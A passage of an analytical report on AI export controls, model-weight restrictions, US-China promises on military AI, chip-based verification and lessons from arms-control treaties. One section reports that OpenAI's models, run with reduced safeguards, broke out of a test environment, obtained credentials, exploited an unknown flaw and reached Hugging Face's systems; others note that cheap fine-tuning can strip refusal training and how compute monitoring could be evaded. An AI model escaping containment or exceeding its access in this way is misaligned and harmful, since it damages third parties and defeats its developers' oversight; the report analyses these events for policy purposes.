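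Security researchers objected that they use the same knowledge to find and report flaws. A researcher in Texas who explained a new vulnerability to a software company in Germany might have needed a licence. After BIS proposed its version of the rule in 2015, it received more than 200 comments, most of them critical, and sought to renegotiate with the other members. In 2017 the members agreed to exempt the reporting of vulnerabilities and the response to attacks. The American rule took effect only in 2022, more than eight years after the original entry.

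The entry had some use. In 2016 Italy withdrew the general export licence of Hacking Team, a spyware company, and required it to seek permission for each sale outside the European Union. Controls of this kind work better on a company with an office and a list of customers than on knowledge that researchers share. Anthropic was also such a company, but defenders ask every day for help finding and fixing flaws in code, which is the request that reportedly alarmed the Commerce Department.

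### Controlling weights before release

The argument for controlling model weights before release is that they can't be controlled afterwards. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. UK AISI points out that publishing the weights permanently gives up all these options. Users can also remove the safeguards built into the model. Gomes cites research in which ten harmful training examples, costing less than 20 cents, undid a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. The same study did this to a closed model through its developer's customisation service, but a developer can change or close such a service.

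A delay of a few months may be useful if defenders use it to repair software. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to 13 large American firms. According to a study that Mediafax describes, the number of flaws these firms found and disclosed rose by about 120 per cent compared with 267 Chinese technology firms that had no access. That was 36 extra flaws per firm each month, on a base of 29. The gain was only about 40 per cent compared with 26 large firms from outside China, which is probably the fairer comparison. However, Anthropic chose the 13 firms, and they may have been unusually ready to use the model. The study also did not measure whether the disclosures prevented attacks.

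This is a good argument for giving defenders access first, but a poor one for the order of 12 June, which locked out attackers and defenders together. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning, and recommend open-weight models as a hedge against another such order. The Decoder reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used open-weight models to help fend off an attack by OpenAI's models. Open-weight models also let an organisation keep sensitive data on its own machines, and UK AISI says some safety research requires open weights.

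Gomes goes further and argues that restricting open-weight models may move risk around without reducing it, because people who lose access turn to unsupervised systems or foreign suppliers. His evidence only partly supports this. It is mostly about chip smuggling and employees using forbidden AI tools at work, neither of which shows what would happen if a developer held back one very capable model. He is more convincing about small and medium-sized models, which are already so widely available that a new restriction would mostly inconvenience people who obey it.

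A licence rule that covered only the most capable unpublished weights and gave defenders early access would avoid much of this harm. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use an existing holding category on its control list to publish technical thresholds, so that developers would know in advance which models concerned the government. The rule would also have to settle whether developers may publish weights above the threshold, a question BIS avoided in entry 4E091. Allowing publication would leave the most dangerous kind of export uncontrolled, while forbidding it would bind American developers but not Moonshot, which TechInformed reports has since released Kimi K3's weights under its own licence.

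## Could an AI agreement start with limits on use?

American export licensing cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing its own model weights, but a promise to limit how AI is used could cover both countries, whichever builds the better model. American and Chinese presidents have made two such promises about military AI, in 2024 and 2026, but neither included a way to check that it was being kept.

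### Two understandings between Washington and Beijing

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, according to the White House, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese account included the same commitment. It covered only that decision, so each country could still use AI to watch for incoming missiles, choose targets or advise its president on whether to launch.

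The understanding of 19 November 2026 sounds much broader, at least as the Americans describe it. President Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that day, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described their agreement on CNBC on 20 November. He referred to AI as "SI", short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for it. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, he said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

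Bessent's three phrases set different limits. Suppose a general orders an attack at dawn and lets drones choose their own targets until evening. A human launched the operation, so the general has kept to the last phrase. But the drones made military decisions all day without a human, which breaks the first.

The Chinese account doesn't make clear which limit applies. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The state news agency presents this as Xi's own remark and doesn't mention military decisions.

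The two governments left the understanding out of the written statements they released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* noted on 28 November that neither government had publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The governments have not yet defined a major military action or said how much a human must do to count as involved.

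The details therefore rest on one official's interview. Bessent was well placed to know, since Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes him as the lead American official on relations with China. But he does not run the armed forces, and he was presenting the understanding as a major achievement of the trip. Seven weeks earlier, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, also mentions two Senate bills from June that aim to preserve human judgement and accountability in the US military. Passing them would give the American half of the promise some legal force, but Congress has passed neither.

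### Autonomous weapons at the UN

Other governments have been trying to write a more precise rule. Since 2014, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which governments banned blinding lasers, have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to work out the elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group decides by consensus, and its task did not include negotiating a treaty.

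Governments disagree about whether to restrict supply as well as use. In April 2018 China said it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. It later defined the unacceptable weapons very narrowly. Among other things, a weapon would have to be impossible to stop once it had started and able to teach itself new abilities beyond what people expected. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China would give up little by renouncing it.

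Pakistan and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, have asked for a ban that also covers development. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in November 2026 that governments must ban the use and distribution of autonomous weapons, according to *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The protocol on blinding lasers also covers use and distribution.

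A ban on use alone would leave armies with weapons they could switch to autonomous operation when a war began. A software setting may determine whether a drone needs an operator's approval for each attack. If the ban also covered development, governments could require designs that cannot attack without an operator's signal. Investigators might then find evidence of a violation in a captured drone. If it had no radio receiver, for example, nobody could have approved its targets after launch.

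### Bans with penalties in the European Union

The European Union has gone further than these talks by legally banning some uses of AI. Since February 2025 its AI Act has prohibited several practices, including social scoring, software that manipulates people in harmful ways, and systems that infer employees' emotions at work. Most of these bans cover selling the system and putting it into service as well as using it. But for live facial recognition by police in public places, the law restricts only use. Police may still use it for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child, normally with permission from a judge or an independent authority.

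A company that breaks one of these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €1.4 billion.

The same equipment often has both lawful and unlawful uses. A haulage firm may use a camera in the cab to detect whether a driver is falling asleep, but using it to score how cheerful the driver seems breaks the ban on inferring emotions at work. European regulators don't have to withhold cameras or chips to enforce that ban. They have a reasonable chance of discovering a breach because the driver can complain and the authorities can demand the firm's documents.

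Other governments could each pass a similar ban into law without inspecting one another. But the European model does not extend to military AI. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and regulators cannot demand documents from a rival country's army.

### What outsiders can't see

A developer can use the same chips and weights to summarise medical records or to choose bombing targets, and the two jobs may look alike from outside the data centre. Investigators could identify a gas attack by examining the victims, but a missile does the same damage whether a person or a program selected the target.

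It is also hard to judge how much a human was involved. Suppose an officer has an eight-hour shift to approve 960 targets that a model has proposed. That leaves 30 seconds to look at the evidence for each target and decide. A government could truthfully say that a human approved every strike, although the officer had little chance to disagree with the model. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure. He also said the Chinese military wanted AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. Careful human review would use up some of the time it hoped to save.

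A government could show its rival a log of each decision, but the log might expose its sources, its targets and how quickly it can respond. A redacted log would be safer to share but easier to fake. Under the compliance condition discussed earlier, if outsiders can almost never detect a violation, a government will keep its promise only when breaking it would gain little or getting caught would be disastrous.

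### Could the chips provide the evidence?

Some researchers hope AI chips could report on their own use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms and rated how ready each was. The ratings are one author's judgement based on published work, so secret research may be further ahead. The table lists five kinds of check.

| Check | What it could establish | Readiness, according to Ansari | What a rival might learn or gain |
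|---|---|---|---|
| Timed replies from a chip | That the chip is within a certain distance of a known server | Software versions are near-term; tamper-resistant hardware needs research | Locations of data centres |
| Cloud records and software that classifies jobs | Who used how much computing power, and whether it looked like AI training | Usable now where the operator cooperates | Customers, and the size and timing of projects |
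| Signed records from protected hardware | How much a chip calculated, and possibly with which program or data | Needs research | Little if the design is sound; potentially a great deal if it has a hidden flaw |
| Chips that stop without a licence | That a chip cannot keep running without approval | Needs research, and faces strong political objections | Possibly the power to shut the chips down |
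| Inspectors on site | What equipment is in the building | Usable now | The building's layout and security |

#### Location

To check a chip's location, a server in a known place sends it a challenge that only that chip's secret key can answer, then times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 4 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 600 kilometres away. A reply from a chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 30 milliseconds. An operator can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without extracting the key or moving the part of the chip that holds it.

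Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough to check where chips are, at a total cost of under $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has security features that could support such a check. This would help to catch smugglers, because a chip sold to Malaysia could no longer be moved to Shanghai undetected. It would not show how a Chinese customer was using a chip that stayed in Malaysia.

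#### Records of the work

Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses and for how long, and the November 2026 chip rule adds checks on who the customer is. Software can use signs such as electricity use and network traffic to guess whether a job is AI training. In one test it was right 95 per cent of the time.

That figure is less impressive when AI training is rare. Suppose a data centre built for scientific work runs 1,000 large jobs, of which ten are AI training, and the software correctly classifies 95 per cent of each kind. It will flag nine or ten of the training jobs but also about 50 of the other 990, so only about one flagged job in six is AI training. Nobody has systematically tested how much worse the software does when a customer tries to fool it. A developer can also split a run into pieces. Ansari cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, an open language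 model released in 2022, could have been hidden as 58 separate jobs.

Better records would have to come from the chips. Under one proposal, chips would save snapshots of a model's weights during training. Inspectors could then rerun part of the training from one snapshot and check whether it produced the next. They would need a computer that both governments trusted, because the snapshots could reveal the developer's methods and the model itself. Ansari also considers flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, in which a small extra processor sits with the AI chip inside a tamper-proof case and records what the chip does. If someone tries to open the case, the device erases its secret keys.

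These records could allow a version of the accounting that nuclear inspectors use:

unexplained chip-hours = chip-hours available − chip-hours idle or spent on declared work

A data centre with 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its records account for 700,000, then 20,000 are missing. That is less than 1 per cent of the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for the final training of V3, so a developer could not have hidden a run of that size in that month's missing hours. But 20,000 chip-hours might be plenty to run a finished model that chooses targets.

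This is a serious weakness for a promise about military decisions. Most of the proposed checks apply to training, but a targeting system uses an already trained model. Ansari finds that researchers have barely begun work on checks for models in use. Even a perfect record would leave the human's role uncertain. It might prove that the program waited for an approval signal, but another program could have sent the signal, or an officer could have pressed the button without looking.

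#### Chips that refuse

A chip could also enforce a rule directly by stopping when its licence runs out. In one design, thousands of small circuits each control an essential part of the chip and count down a computing allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, they shut those parts off until a new licence arrives. Each circuit would need about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use roughly 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Another design would slow an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its normal speed.

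Governments could agree that nobody may start a very large training run until all of them have signed its licence. Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept such a system if the other can switch off its chips in a crisis. Both would also worry about hidden flaws. Aarne and Petrie (2025), who favour flexHEGs, note in *Part III* that people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two encryption standards.

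Their solution for rivals who can't agree on one design is to put two processors in each device, one from each side. The device would lock if the processors' outputs differed, so neither side could cheat just by planting a flaw. But either side might still be able to lock the device by making its own processor give a different output, and an army might fear that more than cheating.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest taking apart or closely testing one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one compromised device is 0.1 per cent if there is only one, 63 per cent if there are 1,000 and 95 per cent if there are 3,000. They say that a single compromised device may be enough to copy a powerful model out of the protected system. Random sampling is therefore much better at preventing a secret data centre, which would need many compromised devices, than at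 preventing a leak. Their other proposed safeguards include cameras and inspectors at the factories.

Ansari makes a similar argument about attacks on finished chips. A government with an advanced laboratory could probably alter a few chips by hand, but not many thousands. This is reassuring for large training runs but much less so for weapons, since a targeting system may need only a few chips. Armies also have existing chips without these features.

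Hardware of this kind is years away. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the new chips to spread widely. If work had begun in April 2026, when the review appeared, the chips would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari thinks the few companies that dominate advanced chipmaking could lose that position between 2032 and 2036, which would make it harder for governments to get the features into every new chip. These dates are rough, but they leave little time for delay.

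### Which limits could come first?

Keeping humans in control of nuclear launches is the strongest candidate for a promise without inspection. A president who lets a machine decide gives up personal control over the most important decision a government can make. And if China broke the promise, the United States would not become safer by doing the same. The main temptation to automate the decision comes from fear that an attack would kill the leadership before it could respond. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that situation, though as far as outsiders know, it left the final decision to officers in a bunker.

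The narrowest version of the 2026 understanding could also rely on governments promising restraint. Leaders have their own reasons for not wanting a large operation to begin without their order. The governments could make the promise more useful by publishing a definition of what it covers and telling each other which commanders must approve which actions. Neither step would require access to chips or command systems.

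Battlefield targeting is much harder to limit. If an enemy jams the radio link, a drone that must wait for an operator may be useless while an autonomous one keeps fighting. An army that is losing has a strong reason to remove the operator, and its enemy may never be able to prove that it did. Restricting chip supply first would not help much, because the weapons need few chips. A ban on particular designs, which inspectors or investigators could examine, looks more promising than a general promise to keep humans involved.

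By contrast, a limit on very large AI training runs would need control of supply first. Inspectors would have to know where the chips were before they could interpret records of how they were used. That would require a registry of chips and some oversight of the factories that make them. Ansari rates a registry as near-term, partly because fewer than two dozen facilities made advanced chips in 2023. American export controls provide only part of this, since they do not give inspectors access to Huawei's production or to the chips already in China. China would have to take part, and it would presumably want the same information about American data centres.

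Even a complete registry would not reveal small experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence, cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of those methods with computing power equivalent to fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher considers groups of chips that small effectively undetectable. A ban on such research would have to rely largely on interviews, resident auditors and rewards for whistleblowers. The American financial regulator offers informants 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which might matter more than money to an officer or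 engineer reporting on a secret military project.

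## Where does the comparison with weapons fail?

AI is a general-purpose technology, so harmful uses are a small part of all its uses. An inspector who finds an AI chip or a file of model weights therefore learns very little about its owner's plans, whereas the purpose of a landmine is clear to anyone who finds one. AI also differs from weapons in who can cause the harm, how quickly a technical limit goes out of date, how much trade a control disrupts and whether there is anything obvious to condemn.

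### One product for every purpose

Almost every military technology has a civilian counterpart, so being dual-use can't by itself explain why arms control fails. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a more precise test based on two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian activity. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

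Inspectors need to see more of a weapons plant if it looks like an ordinary factory. When the technology is used throughout a country's army and economy, they also learn about things other than the weapons they are checking for. For example, an inspector who checks that a factory makes no armed drones may learn how the country builds all its other drones. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of these two problems a "dead zone" for arms control, because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would expose too much.

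They applied the test to 24 technologies, which they split into 29 cases because some changed over time. Five cases fell in the dead zone: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. Only biotechnology led to an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol.

The table gives their ratings for gas, germs and nuclear technology. Landmines and AI are not among the 29 cases, but the same two questions apply to them.

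| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian work? | How widely do people use it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | Usually | Many armies; almost no civilian use | Ban without permanent inspectors |
| Chemical weapons | Not easily | Narrow military use; wide civilian use of related chemicals | Ban with intrusive inspections |
| Biological weapons since 1953 | Not easily | Narrow military use; wide civilian use of related biotechnology | Ban without a verification protocol |
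| Nuclear material | Not easily | Narrow use in both | Inspection of civilian material |
| AI | Not easily | Wide and growing use in both | No treaty limit; unverified promises on military use |

In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe themselves place AI in the dead zone. They argue that an "IAEA for AI" would fail because inspectors would need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the model. A visit to a nuclear power station, by contrast, reveals little about a country's other forces.

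The table also gives a reason not to treat the dead zone as a fixed rule. Chemical and biological weapons have the same ratings, yet the chemical weapons ban has intrusive inspections and the biological weapons ban has none, so something besides the two variables must have mattered. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) mentions disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls in the failed talks on inspecting biological facilities. Vaynman and Volpe also count motor vehicles as strong support for their theory, although their table records no attempt to limit them, and governments may never have wanted to.

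Vaynman and Volpe's theory applies less directly to chips. They left out components such as microprocessors because these are not weapons in themselves. Daley places large groups of AI chips between missile silos, which satellites can identify, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A big data centre is easy to see, but it may serve both a commercial product and an intelligence agency in the same week.

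An export control avoids some of this difficulty. A seller that refuses to sell chips to a whole country doesn't have to distinguish that country's hospitals from its weapons laboratories, but the hospitals lose the chips too.

### Could purpose define the weapon?

The Chemical Weapons Convention's test of purpose and quantity does not work well for a general AI model, because quantity means little when anyone can copy the model. A town with fifty times the chlorine it needs would have to explain the excess, but a hospital and an army can each do their work with one copy of the same weights.

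A definition by purpose could work better for a finished military system. As with blinding lasers, governments could ban systems designed for a forbidden purpose, such as a model trained for targeting and connected to a drone. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) point out in *Mind the Gap* that companies and armed forces already adapt commercial models with military data. They argue that AI has no unique hardware or software that governments could restrict without hindering ordinary computing, and that a system's training data sets it apart. They would therefore consider limiting military and personal data and separating military AI from commercial models.

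Vaynman and Volpe also want to create a separation. Their proposed "AI cartel", a group of leading states and companies, would require military systems to carry verifiable digital marks or run on distinct hardware. They cite long-range rockets as a precedent. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed missiles and space rockets in similar ways, which made them hard to tell apart. By the 1970s both countries had put their missiles in hardened underground silos, while space rockets still stood on open launch pads.

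But each government had its own reason to build silos, because they protected its missiles from attack. A digital mark doesn't protect a military model, and a government that wanted to cheat would leave it off, so a missing mark proves nothing. Vaynman and Volpe accept that their scheme works only if cheating brings a small or short-lived advantage. That condition is hard to meet if, as they also think, AI could cut the time needed to convert a civilian system to military use from months to hours.

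### When the producer is the danger

An arms embargo is meant to keep weapons from reaching someone else, but the developer of an AI model can cause harm without selling it to anyone.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a security test. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the models were running with reduced safeguards in what OpenAI believed was an isolated environment. The models obtained login credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems that run Hugging Face's service. Underhill (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*, reports that an internal research model called IM1 was responsible for most of the activity, and that OpenAI had never intended to release it.

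OpenAI published a technical report in August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The research groups METR and Redwood Research wrote a separate analysis at OpenAI's request. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their analysis does not independently check the earlier warnings.

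American export law did not require OpenAI to get a licence to build and test such a model at home. The executive order of 2 June probably would not have helped either, because it lets developers show the government a model before release, and OpenAI had no plan to release this one. Chip controls do not limit how many chips American developers can buy, and several of those developers make the world's most capable models.

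Much of the press said OpenAI's models had gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski object that this hides the human decisions to reduce safeguards and rely on poor isolation. They conclude that much of the near-term danger lies in how developers contain and deploy their models, which rules about public release don't address. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) likewise think that leading AI laboratories can change global security faster than governments can design rules. If competition encourages developers to cut corners on safety and security, as Miles Brundage argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, then being ahead in the race does not make a laboratory safe.

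Defenders of export controls can reply that fewer well-equipped developers means fewer places where such an accident can happen. They can add that nuclear producers also endangered outsiders, and that governments dealt with that danger separately. In March 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test hit a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew later died. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had failed to agree on a ban on underground tests, for which Daley recounts that the Soviet Union had offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven.

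The test ban limited what the producers of nuclear weapons could do themselves, five years before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. An AI equivalent might require developers to isolate dangerous tests and report escapes. A government could impose these requirements on its own companies without waiting for a treaty, and export controls are no substitute for them.

### Limits that go out of date

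The IAEA's 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium has stood for decades. A limit on compute doesn't last nearly as long, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *f* each year, then:

compute needed after *t* years = original compute ÷ *f*^*t*

The table applies this to a model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold in the abandoned American control on model weights. The last column assumes 757 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their top 16-bit speed. That is the most H100s a foreign data centre can rent to Chinese companies under the November 2026 rule.

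| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after three years | Training time on 757 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | Over ten years |
| Threefold | About 4 × 10^24 | Nearly five months |
| Fourfold | About 1.6 × 10^24 | Two months |
| Sixfold | About 5 × 10^23 | 18 days |

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Its range of five to 14 months means a yearly fall of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that the rate had risen to about fourfold a year. Epoch measured performance by how well models predict text, so the compute needed for a specific dangerous ability, such as writing attack code, may fall faster or more slowly.

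For this reason, Khlaaf and colleagues regard compute as a false measure of ability. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites DeepSeek's efficient models as evidence that chips are not a permanent choke point. But DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia chips, and a company with more chips can use the same methods to build more capable models. Efficiency gains therefore weaken controls meant to keep a particular ability out of reach much more than controls meant to preserve a lead.

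Daley adds that a finished model can gain new abilities by doing more calculation while answering a question, which a training threshold does not capture. He still defends the threshold as a near-term warning sign, because a very large training run needs a lot of chips and electricity and is therefore fairly visible.

Ordinary computers have overtaken American export limits before. The United States restricted exports of powerful computers to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. In early 1998 it began to require notice before a company sold a computer capable of more than 2,000 million theoretical operations per second to any of about 50 countries, including China, Russia and India. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, by boasting that the American government classed it as a weapon. Presidents Clinton and Bush raised the limit repeatedly, to 85,000 million operations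 per second in 2001 and 190,000 million in 2002, which was 95 times the 1998 level.

Officials raised the computer limits so that the rules would not cover widely sold goods. A government that wanted to keep a particular AI ability under control would have to lower its training threshold instead. If training efficiency tripled every year, a limit of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10^24 after three years, close to what DeepSeek used for V3 in 2024. Each cut would cover more developers, most of them doing harmless work. Regular reviews can keep a threshold from becoming absurd, but officials would still have to choose between covering many more developers and letting the ability spread.

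### A large trade and a means of defence

The American halt to landmine exports cost little, because recent sales were only about $1.8 million. Nvidia reported about $17 billion in sales to China, including Hong Kong, for the year to January 2025, which is nearly $2 million an hour. Controls on a trade that large give exporters a strong reason to lobby against them and buyers a strong reason to look for substitutes.

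Losing access to AI, unlike losing access to mines, may deprive a country of more than a weapon, including help in running hospitals and protecting its computer networks. Most countries would also struggle to replace the AI they lost. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for leading AI systems, and that the cost of building the best models rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year.

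The American order that shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed how suddenly access to a model can be cut off. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to leading models is becoming part of national cyber defence. They cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that in 18 months the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated company break-in to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65. Attacks that cheap could come in large numbers, and defenders may need AI to keep up.

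Defenders need the newest model less urgently than it may seem. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations, with the agent doing 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Woodward and Rogoyski say that AI-run campaigns up to then had exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords. Organisations can fix these weaknesses without the newest model.

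Defence against AI attacks is harder to separate from attack than defence against gas was. A government can send its neighbour gas masks without sending any gas, but a model that finds a software flaw for a defender to repair can also find it for an attacker. Licensing trusted defenders, as the United States briefly did that June, partly solves this problem, but it makes foreign hospitals and power companies depend on Washington's approval.

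A large trade can also help an agreement. According to Vaynman and Volpe, American chemical companies could have lost $600 million a year if shut out of the markets regulated by the Chemical Weapons Convention, so they had good reason to take part. Help with civilian nuclear technology similarly made the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty more attractive. AI companies might accept rules that kept foreign markets open to them. The present chip controls create the opposite incentive because they close a market.

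### Nothing obvious to condemn

Campaigners against gas and landmines could show people what the weapons did to a body. A stolen file or a faulty target list may do great harm without looking like a weapon. *The Path of Most Resistance* links the agreements on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to the mass, indiscriminate effects of those weapons, and contrasts these effects with information technology, which is intangible.

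Lamberth and Scharre find that simple bans tend to hold better in war than rules that allow some uses. Any soldier can understand "no gas". But in their view, "no AI" would be too vague, because people disagree about what counts as AI, and too broad, like a nineteenth-century promise not to industrialise.

Campaigners could instead condemn a particular act, such as letting a machine decide whom to kill. Khlaaf and colleagues say that three systems, Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, contributed to a large civilian death toll in Gaza through their error-prone use of personal data. The software's effect is hard to separate from the decisions of the commanders who used it, but systems like these give campaigners something specific to oppose.

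They also note that none of the three was a foundation model, a general-purpose model trained on vast amounts of data. A threshold of 10^26 operations was never meant to cover systems like these three. Public anger about AI in war may therefore help efforts to limit its use in targeting but do little for controls on the largest models.

### Nuclear technology was dual-use too

Nuclear technology shared many of these difficulties. The same enrichment plant can make fuel or bomb material, the trade was valuable, and the producers' tests harmed other people. Governments still built a system of export controls and inspections. They accepted inspectors partly because nuclear plants were fairly isolated from everything else. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants, but didn't mention any risk to the country's armed forces.

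The comparison holds up fairly well for the supply of chips. Advanced chips come from specialised factories run by very few companies, so they have the kind of choke point that Vaynman and Volpe say AI lacks. DeepSeek's success shows that a developer can do more with limited supplies, but it still relied on Nvidia chips. Governments can therefore count and withhold chips much as they do nuclear material, although a count doesn't show what the chips are computing. But the same number of chips may allow greater abilities next year.

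Model weights have much less in common with uranium than chips do. Before anyone publishes or steals them, they are more like the centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands. Even with those designs, Pakistan needed years to buy parts and build a plant, while someone who steals a model's weights can run it as soon as they have enough chips. Once the weights are public, the nuclear comparison is no longer useful. Until then, a government doesn't need an export control to regulate how well developers at home guard them.

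## Do chip controls make a later AI agreement easier or harder to reach?

Washington can deny chips to China without Beijing's consent, but any rule that limits both countries needs both to agree. People who want such a rule disagree about whether chip controls help. Some see them as the start of a regime that China could eventually join. Others think they offer too little to bargain with and cause too much resentment. Other people support the controls because they don't believe an agreement would hold.

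### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes turning the controls into a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). An International AI Agency would set safety and security standards for the largest training runs and check that governments enforced them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would promise not to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that had failed the agency's checks.

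Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to take part at first, because the companies that dominate the supply chain are there. Belfield argues that once these governments regulated their own developers, they would not want to sell chips to a "compute haven" where other developers could escape the rules. Other countries would join to keep buying chips, and in return they would have to regulate large training runs at home and keep track of their chips. He expects this pressure to last because a country that stockpiled this year's chips would soon need newer ones to keep up.

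The work would begin with a registry of chips and their owners. Reports from as few as six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start it. Random audits and security features on the chips would follow. Members would wait until the last phase to withhold chips from countries that stayed out. Governments could therefore take the early steps before deciding whether they wanted the treaty.

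Belfield concedes that the agreement would divide countries much as the NPT does, and that big chip buyers such as Saudi Arabia might resent it. He thinks the agreement would treat China better than the export controls do, because China could regain access by meeting the standards. But he expects the agency to start without China, partly because China objects to the chip controls that would give the agreement its force.

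### Tracking chips for a halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) proposes a draft treaty with China as a founding member. The United States and China would lead a council that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, less than a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring.

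To enforce these limits, governments would find the AI chips that already exist, track new ones as factories make them, and put large groups of chips under inspection. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored site. Running at 40 per cent of their top 16-bit speed, 16 H100s would perform 10^22 operations in about 18 days and 10^24 in five years. The American rule of November 2026 allows a foreign data centre to rent 757 H100s to Chinese companies, 47 times the limit for an unmonitored site.

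The draft treaty keeps export controls on AI chips and the inputs for making them, to put pressure on countries that refuse to join. American officials' experience of controlling these goods would be useful then. But today's controls could make a halt harder to verify. Smugglers have hidden an unknown number of chips, and every chip factory that China builds to replace American supplies is another one to monitor. A treaty might have to offer amnesty to owners who declare smuggled chips.

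Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up America's lead in AI and that governments are not yet willing to sign anything like it. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

### Buying time with a lead

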